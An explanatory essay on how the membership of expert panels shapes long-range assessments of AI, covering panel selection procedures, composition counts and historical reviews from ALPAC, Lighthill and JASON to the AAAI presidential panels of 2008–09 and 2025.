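# Who writes long-range assessments of AI, and how panel membership shapes them

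## How a panel is chosen and how its report gets written

A long-range assessment of AI is a report in which a group of experts describes the state of the technology and its likely development and effects over years or decades. Governments, universities, learned societies and the United Nations have commissioned such reports since the 1960s. The reports are mainly for policymakers, though some are also written for researchers, companies and the general public. The experts mostly do no new research. They read what others have published, weigh it and agree on a summary, and another group might weigh the same work differently.

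Critics therefore look closely at panel composition, meaning the mix of disciplines, employers, regions and prior opinions among the authors. They often complain that panels are dominated by developers (people who work for, or have a major financial interest in, an organisation that builds AI systems) or by a single discipline, computer science. Judging either complaint requires knowing at which stages a member can change the report's text.

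### From sponsor to sign-off

Two advisory bodies older than most AI panels have published step-by-step accounts of their procedures. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a non-governmental institution, advise the federal government under an 1863 charter. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, reviews climate research for 194 governments.

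The process starts with a sponsor and a charge, the written instruction that sets out what a panel will examine, over what period and for whom. According to the National Academies' *Our Study Process*, staff and board members settle the charge with the sponsor before they look for a committee, and the sponsor has no control over the study after that. Future members usually have no say in the charge, but it shapes the membership because the Academies use it to decide what expertise and which perspectives the committee needs. The IPCC also fixes its outline before it picks authors. For its third assessment it picked authors first, and the managers then found they lacked the expertise for parts of the outline, according to *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, a Cambridge University Press chapter on how the IPCC writes.

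A panel's charge can also exclude a subject, regardless of who the members are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had covered.

The chair may matter more than any other member, since chairs often help choose the rest. At the IPCC, the co-chairs and vice-chairs of each working group select the lead authors. In the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), run from Stanford University, a Standing Committee sets the questions and recruits authors, and a Study Panel writes the report. The UN's scientific panel on AI instead elects its two co-chairs from its existing members.

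Recruitment determines whose reading and doubts inform a panel's discussions. The National Academies collect suggestions, propose a slate and post a provisional list for 20 days of public comment. The IPCC takes nominations from governments and observer organisations, and received 2,858 from 105 countries for its sixth assessment. *The Order of Scientific Assessment* describes how staff then rank nominees by citation counts and similar measures, which favour researchers at well-funded English-speaking universities. The imbalance begins with the nominations. In an IPCC survey, over 90% of the developed countries that replied had nominated authors for the fourth assessment, against about half of the developing and transition countries. Only 38 members replied, and the true gap may be wider, since the countries that didn't reply were probably also less interested in nominating.

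The panel then divides up the chapters. An IPCC chapter has 6 to 16 lead authors and usually two coordinating lead authors. The text returns to the coordinators after every round of comment, which gives them editorial power, and more of it if their institutions can lend them research assistants. Authors also invite outside contributors, who tend to be colleagues or members of the same networks. In the first four assessments, 90% of these contributors came from industrialised countries. Counting a panel's members by field doesn't show who shapes each chapter, since a panel with five economists may still have a computer scientist in charge of the chapter on jobs.

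The authors must then decide what evidence to admit. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the IPCC prompted partly by errors in its fourth assessment, found that lead authors had considerable influence over which viewpoints a chapter discussed. Some scientists told the reviewers that chapters did not always cite views the lead authors disagreed with. Standards of evidence also vary by field. Peer-reviewed articles made up 84% of the references in the physical-science volume of the third assessment but 36% in the volume on cutting emissions. A strict rule in favour of journal articles would therefore have excluded far more of the evidence used in some disciplines than in others.

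Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the panel warned about developers assessing the safety of their own systems, yet relied heavily on developers' and related evidence for its claims about capabilities. Developers can therefore influence a report without sitting on the panel.

Panels usually aim for consensus text, wording that all or nearly all members accept even if they disagree on the reasons. A single reluctant member can get "will" changed to "may". Readers cannot tell from the finished sentence who wanted the change, and the National Academies deliberate in private and keep their drafts confidential even after publication.

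Outside review brings in people the recruiters left out. The National Academies ask anonymous reviewers whether the evidence supports the findings and whether the text stays within the charge. Under National Academies guidelines, reviewers need not agree with the findings. The industry reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, none of which employed anyone on the writing team. These companies could comment, but the writers chose which comments to accept.

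Someone outside the panel may give the text its final approval. Government delegates approve the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers line by line, though the scientists determine its content. At the National Academies, both the committee members and the institution's officials sign off on the report. Any member may publish a dissent, and the sponsor gets no chance to suggest changes.

### Four aspects of composition and one way to count them

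A panel member's discipline, employer, region and prior opinions can each affect a report differently. Discipline affects which methods and literature a member trusts, and region affects which problems look urgent. An employer gives a member something to gain or lose, and sometimes private knowledge. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2025) asks staff to consider all four factors when they form a committee.

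A composition count is a tally of members by main discipline and by employer on the date of appointment. Each member counts once under each heading:

- Discipline is the field of the member's main post or, where the post has no clear field, of the highest degree.
- Employer is the organisation that pays the largest part of the member's salary, with one override: anyone who also works for an AI developer, or has a major financial interest in one, counts as a developer.

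Asking for a single main field has a precedent. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of expert opinion, asked respondents for their "main home academic discipline", and 107 of 170 chose computer science. This method leaves out one field for anyone who has two.

A third column can give each member's region, based on the country of their employer. Members' prior opinions are hard to count, because a roster does not record them and sorting people into camps takes judgement, so they belong in a note on what members had said in public before they joined.

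A hypothetical panel of ten has three computer scientists, two of whom work for AI companies. One of its two economists also works for an AI company, and the other is a professor with a large shareholding in one. The remaining members are an AI company's in-house lawyer, a philosopher from a company ethics team, a psychologist who tests a company's products on users, a law professor, and a political scientist from a government ministry.

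| Main discipline | Members | Of whom developers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 3 | 2 |
| Economics | 2 | 2 |
| Law | 2 | 1 |
| Philosophy | 1 | 1 |
| Psychology | 1 | 1 |
| Political science | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

This panel is well mixed by discipline, with six fields and none in the majority, but seven of its ten members work for AI developers. Developer employees and insiders need separate counts. An insider is someone whose main occupation is AI research, and everyone else is an outsider. Only the three computer scientists on this panel are insiders, and one of them is a university professor with no stake in any company.

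### Why influence is hard to prove

Suppose these ten people write a mild chapter on risk. The seven developers may have softened it, or the sponsor may have asked for a report on economic opportunity and picked company staff because the question seemed to call for them. In the second case, the charge would explain both the roster and the mildness, and ten university philosophers with the same instructions might have written much the same chapter. This requires no bad faith, since the National Academies choose members to fit the charge as a matter of good practice.

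People also choose their own disciplines, and someone who expects AI to transform the world has more reason to go into AI research than someone who doubts it. If the computer scientists on a panel forecast faster progress than the sociologists do, the difference may come from their training or from expectations they held before it.

A case from US climate policy shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of a panel's members from the effects of its sponsor and procedure. *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright hand-picked five researchers who question prevailing climate science, shortly after the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the sixth National Climate Assessment. The five met in secret at least 18 times and concluded that warming might do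 less economic damage than people commonly believe. The case is good evidence that a sponsor can get a very different report, but the sponsor and the procedure changed along with the authors, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from the members.

Several kinds of evidence could do better:

- Comparable panels with different members, ideally with the same charge, the same evidence and the same drafting rules. Researchers have made comparisons of this sort for medical and climate panels.
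- Successive drafts, which show when a sentence changed. Review comments may then show who asked for the change; the IPCC released those on its fourth assessment.
- Dissents, which tie a view to a name. Their absence proves little, since a member may accept a softened sentence in return for not dissenting.
- Accounts by members. These can explain motives that no draft records, but people remember their own part generously.
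- Votes or forecasts recorded person by person. Developers and everyone else on the panel have then answered the same question, so the charge cannot explain a gap between them. Self-selection still can.

Most AI panels leave only some of this behind. Tucker and colleagues, for instance, observe that the UN panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. They add that, without an account of how the panel ranked its topics, readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the panel's considered judgement or its membership. A match like this between a panel's members and its report seems best treated as a reason to look further.

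### The defence, and the usual remedies

The standard reply to both criticisms is that only people close to the technology can judge it. Grosz and Stone, who respectively chaired AI100's first Standing Committee and first Study Panel, wanted an assessment by "the people at the heart of technological developments" (*A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, 2018).

The defence that insiders understand the technology is strong when the question is what AI systems will be able to do in two years, since outsiders mostly see what laboratories choose to publish. It is much weaker when the question is how those systems will affect courts or wages, where lawyers and economists know things that engineers do not. It also supports including insiders in general more than developers in particular, because a university researcher may understand the technology without having a stake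 in it, except where the relevant knowledge exists only inside companies.

The National Academies require a search before anyone can claim that no qualified expert is free of conflicts. Their policy bars from a committee anyone with a financial interest that its work could directly and predictably affect, including anyone currently employed by a company with such an interest. They waive the bar only after failing to find someone else who has the expertise, is available and has no conflict, and they must publish the waiver.

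The same policy treats opinions differently from interests. A conflict of interest is a financial or professional stake that could influence a member's judgement, and a financial conflict normally disqualifies a person. A strong opinion does not disqualify someone who remains open to changing it, but the Academies may add members with contrasting views. Members must also disclose business ties from the past five years and any publication from that period that takes a position on a central issue. These disclosures help readers allow for possible bias, but they do not change who writes the report.

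Balance rules restrict who can sit on a panel, and their effect depends on what they count. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows no more than two of the UN panel's 40 members to share an affiliation. This prevents any one company from filling the panel with its own employees, but a panel of two employees from each of 20 AI companies would satisfy this rule.

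The best-known balance rule is in the US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which governs outside groups that advise federal agencies. The law, now in *Title 5* of the U.S. Code, requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions it performs. It also guards against inappropriate influence by special interests or the authority that appoints the members. The Act exempts committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve. An agency that sets up a committee at its own discretion must submit a plan for balancing the membership, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*.

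Courts have found the balance rule hard to apply. Walters (2012), in *The Justiciability of Fair Balance under the Federal Advisory Committee Act*, describes a dispute over a food-safety committee of 18. Its charter called for expertise in fields such as microbiology, and its members included six people from the food industry, six federal employees and two academics. The plaintiffs objected to the industry ties and to the lack of a consumer representative with public health expertise, and they lost. One judge thought it "quite artificial and arbitrary" for a court to sort points of view into a few categories. Another would let a court step in only if industry were the sole group on the committee. By 2012 two federal appeals circuits had held that courts could not enforce the rule at all, and at least two others would hear such cases but deferred heavily to the agency. Walters proposed that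 judges examine a committee's record, instead of its roster, to see whether the members had aired all the relevant viewpoints.

In January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the Energy Department had violated the Act in its handling of its climate group. According to an account posted by the International District Energy Association (2026), the judge said the department did not deny that it had failed to assemble a balance of viewpoints. He nevertheless refused to stop the department from using the report or keeping it online.

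## Reviews of AI written mostly from outside the field

Grosz and Stone wanted the people closest to AI to assess it, but funding bodies have sometimes wanted outsiders to do it. In 1966, 1973 and 2017, government sponsors received reviews of AI, or of one branch of it, from authors who mostly worked in other fields. All three reviews were sceptical. AI researchers have often replied that outsiders misjudge a field they do not practise. The scepticism has other possible explanations, since the sponsors may have had doubts before they asked, and the systems of the day may have been as poor as the authors thought.

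### ALPAC on machine translation, 1966

By 1963 the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had paid for about a decade of research on machine translation, mainly from Russian. On behalf of all three, the Foundation's director asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee to advise them on research and development in the field. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964.

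ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) lists the committee's members and their employers. Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), a historian's account, gives most of their backgrounds.

| Member | Employer | Background |
|---|---|---|
| John R. Pierce (chair) | Bell Telephone Laboratories | Electrical engineer |
| John B. Carroll | Harvard University | Psychologist |
| Eric P. Hamp | University of Chicago | Linguist |
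| Charles F. Hockett | Cornell University | Linguist; resigned in December 1964 |
| David G. Hays | RAND Corporation | Former machine translation researcher |
| Anthony G. Oettinger | Harvard University | Former machine translation researcher |
| Alan Perlis | Carnegie Institute of Technology | AI researcher |

ALPAC was a mixed panel. Perlis worked in AI, while Hays and Oettinger had left machine translation after becoming disillusioned with its progress, so they knew the field but had already formed an opinion of it. Companies that built translation systems had no members on the panel, but their researchers testified.

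The committee made its most important choice at the outset, when it decided why agencies were funding this research. It reasoned that an agency could fund the work either as challenging science relevant to its mission, or because it promised a practical benefit, whether early savings, better performance or a way to meet an operational need. It concluded that most of the funding was for practical benefit, so it judged machine translation as a product competing with human translators.

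Human translators were plentiful. The Joint Publications Research Service, a federal office, had 4,000 freelance translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The whole government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation, and ALPAC found no intelligence organisation asking for more money to hire human translators.

The cost comparison relied on figures from the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, where staff corrected machine translations by hand. This cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for the division's own translators and $33 for contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per 1,000 English words. A Russian text usually has more words in English, but not enough to close that gap. The service also promised 50 pages in 15 days, while the division's machine translations took 109 days on average because of editing,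 production and queues.

Machine translations were harder to understand than human ones. The American Institutes for Research tested readers on raw machine translations, corrected machine translations and ordinary human translations of the same Russian documents. With raw machine translations in physics, readers were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than with human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Correction narrowed the comprehension gap from 29% to 13% in physics, but only from 25% to 23% in the earth sciences.

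Hutchins thinks some of the committee's other comparisons were unfair. It printed garbled passages from four current systems beside twelve tidy sentences from a 1954 demonstration, and remarked that the older output was more readable. Researchers had built the 1954 program for a restricted set of sentences, whereas the newer systems had to translate an article on space biology without preparation. The committee did not mention that two of the four were still prototypes. In an editing experiment, eight translators found correcting machine output harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six found it about the same, yet the main text quoted at length from a translator who disliked the editing. Hutchins also disputes the famous figure of $20 million for ten years of research. That figure included equipment, work abroad and $59,000 for ALPAC itself, and the true amount may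 have been $12–13 million.

The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", though it said a sudden advance was possible but very unlikely. It recommended support for computational linguistics as a science, and for practical aids to human translators. When an Academy committee reviewed the report, some people feared that agencies would take it as a reason to stop funding computational linguistics too. Pierce then wrote a statement asking for $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, and the Academy printed it at the front of the report.

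Researchers inside the field gave much the same account of the state of the art. Victor Yngve, who led machine translation research at MIT, wrote to Pierce that the output was useless without editing and probably uneconomical with it. Paul Garvin of Bunker-Ramo, which had built one of the four systems, said he would not advise the company to sell such a service. Yngve began his letter by agreeing with Pierce's view, so Pierce, the chair, had evidently already told him what it was. But Yngve was also convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, and he wanted to continue the work.

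The committee was willing to see that research continue, as long as nobody justified it by practical results. A panel from inside the field could have reached the same verdict on the technology. The committee's funding advice depended more on its test of practical usefulness, which suited agencies that had Russian documents to read. A panel that accepted the scientific justification could have used the same evidence to argue for more research.

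The report greatly reduced funding, though people sometimes exaggerate its effect. Hutchins wrote in 1996 that it ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, but his *Machine translation over fifty years* (2001) gives the period as more than a decade. Several projects lost their funding before the committee reported, including Georgetown University's after 1963, which suggests that some sponsors already had doubts. Others survived into the 1970s. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, found few American projects left. Research revived in the 1980s, according to Hutchins in *Machine Translation*.

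The committee was right about the quality of the systems but wrong about demand. It measured the market by what people already paid translators, about $22 million a year nationally. When it learned that requests for one free translation programme were five times the supply, it dismissed them because "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable". Machine translation is now free or nearly free, and people use it for messages and web pages that nobody would have paid a translator to translate.

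### The Lighthill report, 1973

Sir James Lighthill cited the American review when he called machine translation one of the most notorious disappointments in AI. Lighthill was Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge and an authority on fluid flow. Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, had been receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the Edinburgh group wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, commissioned a survey from someone outside the field. Lighthill was its only author, and he had done no AI research.

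Lighthill spent two months on the survey, or 39 full days according to expenses found in Lighthill's papers (Agar, 2020, *What is science for*). The council printed the survey with four replies, so *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains both the attack and the defence.

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by its long-term purpose:

- A, for advanced automation, covered machines meant to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading printed characters or inferring chemical structures.
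- B, for building robots, was supposed to be a bridge between the other two. His robots included programs without bodies, such as chess players and programs that stacked imaginary blocks.
- C, for computer-based research on the central nervous system, covered programs that served as models of brains and minds.

He thought that A and C had achieved respectable results, though fewer than their researchers had hoped, and that B had failed. Since B was the only link between A and C, he doubted that AI was a coherent field.

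His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion, which means that the number of ways to combine items of knowledge grows very rapidly as a program stores more of them. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland restated it in terms of search. A program with n options at each step, looking r steps ahead, has n^r paths to consider. With ten options, ten steps give 10 billion paths and twenty give 100 billion billion. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further.

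Programs could avoid much of this search by using heuristics, rules of thumb that steer them towards promising paths. Lighthill replied that the rules came from people. A chess program scored positions with a formula that human players had devised, and the machine contributed only speed and reliability. Even so, the best programs played only as well as an experienced county club amateur. The program DENDRAL worked well because its builders had given it detailed knowledge of chemistry. Lighthill inferred that AI succeeded in narrow subjects that programmers knew thoroughly, and that a general problem solver was "as remote as ever". He predicted that over the next 25 years A would merge with engineering and C with psychology and neurobiology, while B would lose prestige and then funding.

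The replies did not split strictly by discipline. Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex who said he was no expert in AI, wrote the longest defence of category B. He wanted B to stand for basic research into the mechanisms of intelligence, and argued that its ideas and programming languages had contributed far more to A and C than they had to B. He wrote that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and that one of their goals was to limit it with heuristics. He called Lighthill's doubt that this could work for large stores of knowledge "almost an act of faith". But he also thought that Britain had little first-class basic research and that much of the work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories.

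Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. He pointed out that several ideas AI researchers claimed as their own had come from elsewhere in computing, and he thought "artificial intelligence" too vague a label to have a policy about. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, of Edinburgh's Theoretical Psychology Unit, shared Lighthill's scepticism about the technology but complained that Lighthill cared more about the brain's hardware than its software. He thought AI's main value was in providing precise, testable models of thought.

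Donald Michie, who had founded Edinburgh's AI group, objected most strongly. He wrote that a robot, like a wind tunnel, is equipment for testing theories. Nobody would call building wind tunnels the bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight, he argued, because the real bridge is aerodynamics, the science in which Lighthill had made his name.

Lighthill's outside status only partly explains his verdict. Agar argues that the council gave him a preliminary steer, and the Royal Society (2025) calls it quite a strong one. Agar also finds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stayed close to practical problems. Many researchers inside a field share that view, and it would have counted against category B whoever held it. Even the three categories may have come from inside the field. In an earlier report to the same council, Michie had drawn computer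 science and brain research as the two ends of a dumbbell, joined by a bridge with a question mark on it.

Michie and Sutherland both wanted British groups to get the American computer, a PDP-10. An overview in the online edition of the symposium describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. AI research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme began only in September 1982. By then Needham had changed his emphasis, and in October he and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a stronger AI group at Edinburgh. Lighthill told an interviewer in 1986 that AI had developed very much as he had forecast.

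Later progress overturned several of Lighthill's judgements. He thought handwriting recognition was completely out of reach and the money spent on recognising ordinary speech was wholly wasted, but phones now recognise both. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, about 25 years after he finished his survey, though it combined fast search with human chess knowledge much as he had described. He refused to speculate beyond 2000, and no general problem solver appeared before then. His broader view that success would belong to specialised programs has since proved wrong, as single models now converse, write software and prove theorems.

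### JASON on AI and defence, 2017

JASON is a group of scientists, many of them physicists, that has advised the US government since about 1960. The Defense Department asked JASON to review AI research and its possible military uses. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* is credited to the group, so its authors are harder to count than ALPAC's.

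JASON was enthusiastic about much of AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2017), which quoted JASON's report at length, the group credited multi-layer neural networks with "broad and unforeseen successes" since 2010 and recommended that the department keep funding basic research. JASON also warned that developers had not systematically addressed reliability, ease of debugging or resistance to attack, and that these gaps could block military use.

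JASON was sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a human-like ability to pursue long-term goals and act with purpose. It said existing weapons with some autonomy were "not even a small step" towards AGI, because they followed complicated rules and set no goals of their own. Yet according to ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*, JASON wrote that successes in AI kept shifting the boundary between existing AI and hoped-for AGI. If ordinary progress moves that boundary, the two kinds of research are less separate than the rest of JASON's argument suggests.

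In the report's best-known sentence, as The Verge Today quotes it, JASON wrote that to most computer scientists the claimed threats to humanity's survival "seem at best uninformed". It added that these fears came from predictions about AGI, a small area of research that was more visible than its size or success deserved.

The wording is narrower than the ITPro headline. JASON attributed the opinion to computer scientists, so a group made up largely of outsiders was relying on the authority of insiders. Insiders were probably not so united. Respondents to the expert survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, who answered in 2012 and 2013, estimated about a one in three chance that machine superintelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Some of them had attended conferences on AGI, so they were hardly typical of computer scientists, but they were not uninformed.

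Outsiders were not alone in dismissing the threat. The first AI100 report, written mainly by AI researchers and published in the same months, also found no imminent threat to humankind. But the evidence of the time allowed a less dismissive answer. In October 2016, the White House science office acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them, according to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on such risks and had made a submission. The sponsor's question also encouraged a focus on current weapons and near-term uses.

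JASON's concerns about reliability have held up much better than its treatment of AGI as a minor issue. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee in March to consider what the government would do if, within a few years, a company could supply the equivalent of a million elite programmers on demand. Expert opinion on existential risk also became harder to summarise as JASON had done. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Nobody has settled whether the threat is real, but the people who take it seriously can no longer be described as "uninformed".

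### Would insiders have judged better?

AI researchers made the case against outsiders most fully in response to Lighthill. Michie complained that Lighthill had never asked the leading Americans for their views, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of Britain's. Their names appeared in his list of sources because he had read their work. Lighthill had also visited Edinburgh without asking to see its experimental robotics. John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, observed in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers.

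The missing citations were a weakness because readers could not check which results Lighthill had in mind. Sutherland also found a factual problem that a specialist reviewer might have caught. Lighthill credited only one concept to category C, a short-term visual store in the brain, but that concept had come from computer science, and the evidence for it came from experiments that involved no programming.

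Specialists would not necessarily have made better forecasts. Respected scientists wrote to Lighthill in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill's own long-range forecast was closer to what happened in those years. Sutherland and Michie put their hopes in languages such as PLANNER, which let programmers encode knowledge as procedures. The later breakthroughs in speech and translation came mostly from networks that learned from large amounts of data, and JASON called those successes unforeseen.

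One comparison does suggest that membership mattered. In 1972, the same year as Lighthill's review, a panel of computer professionals also working for the Science Research Council considered the research he put in categories A and B, and recommended special encouragement for the field. But the panel was reviewing computing as a whole, and its members had reason to want more money for computing. Longuet-Higgins also thought its reasoning poor. He complained that it had grouped an unlikely assortment of subjects under "machine intelligence" simply because none of them seemed to require the study of human thought.

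## The AAAI panels of 2008–09 and 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the main scientific society for AI researchers. Its presidents have twice chosen a panel to assess where the field is going, in 2008 and 2024. Neither study had a government sponsor, and nearly every member was a professional AI researcher. Lighthill's critics had wanted people who practised AI to judge the field, as these two panels did.

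### The 2008–09 panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then AAAI's president, commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the origin of AI100, which he founded, to the panel.

The panel's charge, which is still on AAAI's website, was to consider the nature and timing of possible successes in AI, including machines that match or surpass human abilities. The panel was also to respond to concerns about losing control of such machines, and to consider guidelines for research and policies that might constrain autonomous systems. Its report would address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". That wording allowed members to find some of the fears justified, but it called them anxieties before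 the panel had examined them.

The panel had 25 members, including the chairs. All but one were computer scientists, counting Greg Cooper, who worked in medical informatics. The exception was Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex. The panel had no lawyers or economists, although its charge included legal and economic questions. At least three members count as developers: Horvitz, Tom Dean of Google, and Sebastian Thrun, who worked for both Google and Stanford. Most of the others were university professors.

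Members talked by email and phone for several months and then met on 21–22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. AAAI's group photograph shows 19 of the 25 members. The chairs chose the site partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, but they also played down the parallel. The biologists had met during a moratorium on experiments, after a sudden advance in their ability to modify genes, whereas AI had progressed gradually and many researchers found its pace disappointing.

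The panel worked in three subgroups. AAAI's website lists the subject of one, led by Milind Tambe, as potentially disruptive advances and their timing. In the chairs' interim report of August 2009, the corresponding subgroup covered shorter-term challenges such as privacy and malicious software. The chairs did not explain the change and gave no dates for any future advance, so the part of the panel's charge about timing went largely unanswered.

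The most dramatic possibilities fell to another subgroup, on pace, concerns and control. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The panel was equally sceptical of a "coming singularity", the radical transformation that some futurists expect AI to bring, and of a large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The chairs gave little argument for these views beyond the field's record of gradual progress. They associated the fears mainly with futurists, science fiction and the general public.

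The subgroup nevertheless wanted more research. Horvitz and Selman described a "shared sense" that it would be valuable to find better ways to understand and verify how complex systems behave, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Only "some panelists" wanted work to define an intelligence explosion more precisely, which the chairs thought would help people judge its likelihood and risks. This wording suggests that members agreed more about verification than about studying an explosion.

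Scepticism is compatible with a call for research, since people often prepare for events they think unlikely. The subgroup's advice on outreach is harder to reconcile with the research proposals. The subgroup suggested reassuring people outside the field by telling them about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, but the chairs themselves said that understanding that likelihood required technical work.

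The panel's warnings about nearer-term problems have held up better. Members warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learned about its victims over a long period and then acted in secret. They knew of no such cases but recommended research on defences before any appeared. The subgroup on ethics and law considered who should be liable when an autonomous system causes unforeseen harm, and how people might respond to machines that appear to care about them. It recommended involving ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, though the panel included almost none.

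Both chairs and six other members presented highlights at a conference in Pasadena on 15 July 2009, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Ten days later the *New York Times* ran an article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". *New Scientist* followed with "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?", according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. The interim report emphasised how comfortable the panel's members were, but readers of the headlines could easily have thought the panel was alarmed.

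Some people who took the risks more seriously complained that the panel had published nothing to justify its scepticism. The complaint is fair for the interim report, and no final report seems to have followed. A 2012 book on the singularity reprinted *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012) with a commentary that treated the singularity as a real prospect. The commentator was not especially alarmed either, and expected more and more people to join the effort, "mostly for happy reasons".

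Within about five years, in slides for a talk titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. Warnings about risk had come from outside AI, and members had found them too alarmist. Since then, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. His account suggests that members may have discounted the warnings partly because they came from outsiders, whatever their merits.

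### The 2025 panel

Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher and AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025, led the Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research. Its report, AAAI (2025), appeared that March. Rossi wrote that she had selected "a very diverse group of 24 experienced AI researchers", so the panel had 25 members including her. AAAI's executive director, Meredith Ellison, told Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026) that she and Rossi had worked together on possible topics and members. The panel then settled the main subjects itself. It worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly through monthly calls, and met in person for one day in January.

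| | 2008–09 panel | 2025 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 25 | 25 |
| Computer scientists | 24 | 25 |
| Developers | At least 3 | At least 6 |
| Members with employers in the United States | 19 | 16 |
| Members with employers in China | 0 | 0 |
| Members who served on both panels | 7 | 7 |

The 2025 panel was diverse in AI specialty and somewhat diverse in geography, but not in discipline. Four members listed an affiliation with a company that builds AI systems: Rossi, Horvitz, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, and Peter Stone, who worked for both Sony AI and the University of Texas. At least two others had ties to such companies that their listed affiliations don't show. Rodney Brooks, listed under MIT, had co-founded the robotics company Robust.AI, and Tambe, listed under Harvard, also worked for Google. No member came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

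Another 15 people contributed to individual chapters, and five of them worked for companies. Contributors from NVIDIA and Google, which both design AI chips, helped with the chapter on hardware. Yoshua Bengio, Peter Norvig of Google and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research helped with the chapter on AGI.

The report has 17 chapters on subjects including reasoning, agents, evaluation, sustainability, geopolitics and the role of universities. Each chapter covers its subject's history, current trends and open challenges, and summarizes the views of AAAI's wider community. Rossi wanted the study to identify the trajectory of AI research, a much broader task than the 2008 panel's. General AI and loss of control, which had been central to the 2008 panel's charge, therefore took up a small part of the report.

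### What the survey asked

Ellison wanted the report to include the views of the wider community as well as those of "the smaller cadre of experts". The panel's survey drew 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Most were affiliated mainly with universities (67%) or corporate research (19%). Some 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe. The vast majority named AI as one of their main fields. Respondents chose to take part, and there were few of them compared with the 10,000 people who attended AAAI's 2026 conference.

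In the best-known result, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Scaling means using more computing power and data to build larger versions of existing systems. The question, as quoted in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), had no deadline, and people could reasonably disagree about which approaches were "current".

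News outlets turned this into a broader claim. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported the figure as 76% of 475 respondents, but people could choose which subjects to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a body, such as a robot). The percentages in the ethics and safety chapter, such as 58.75% and 74.38%, are consistent with about 160 respondents. If between 31% and 55% of the sample answered the AGI questions, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people.

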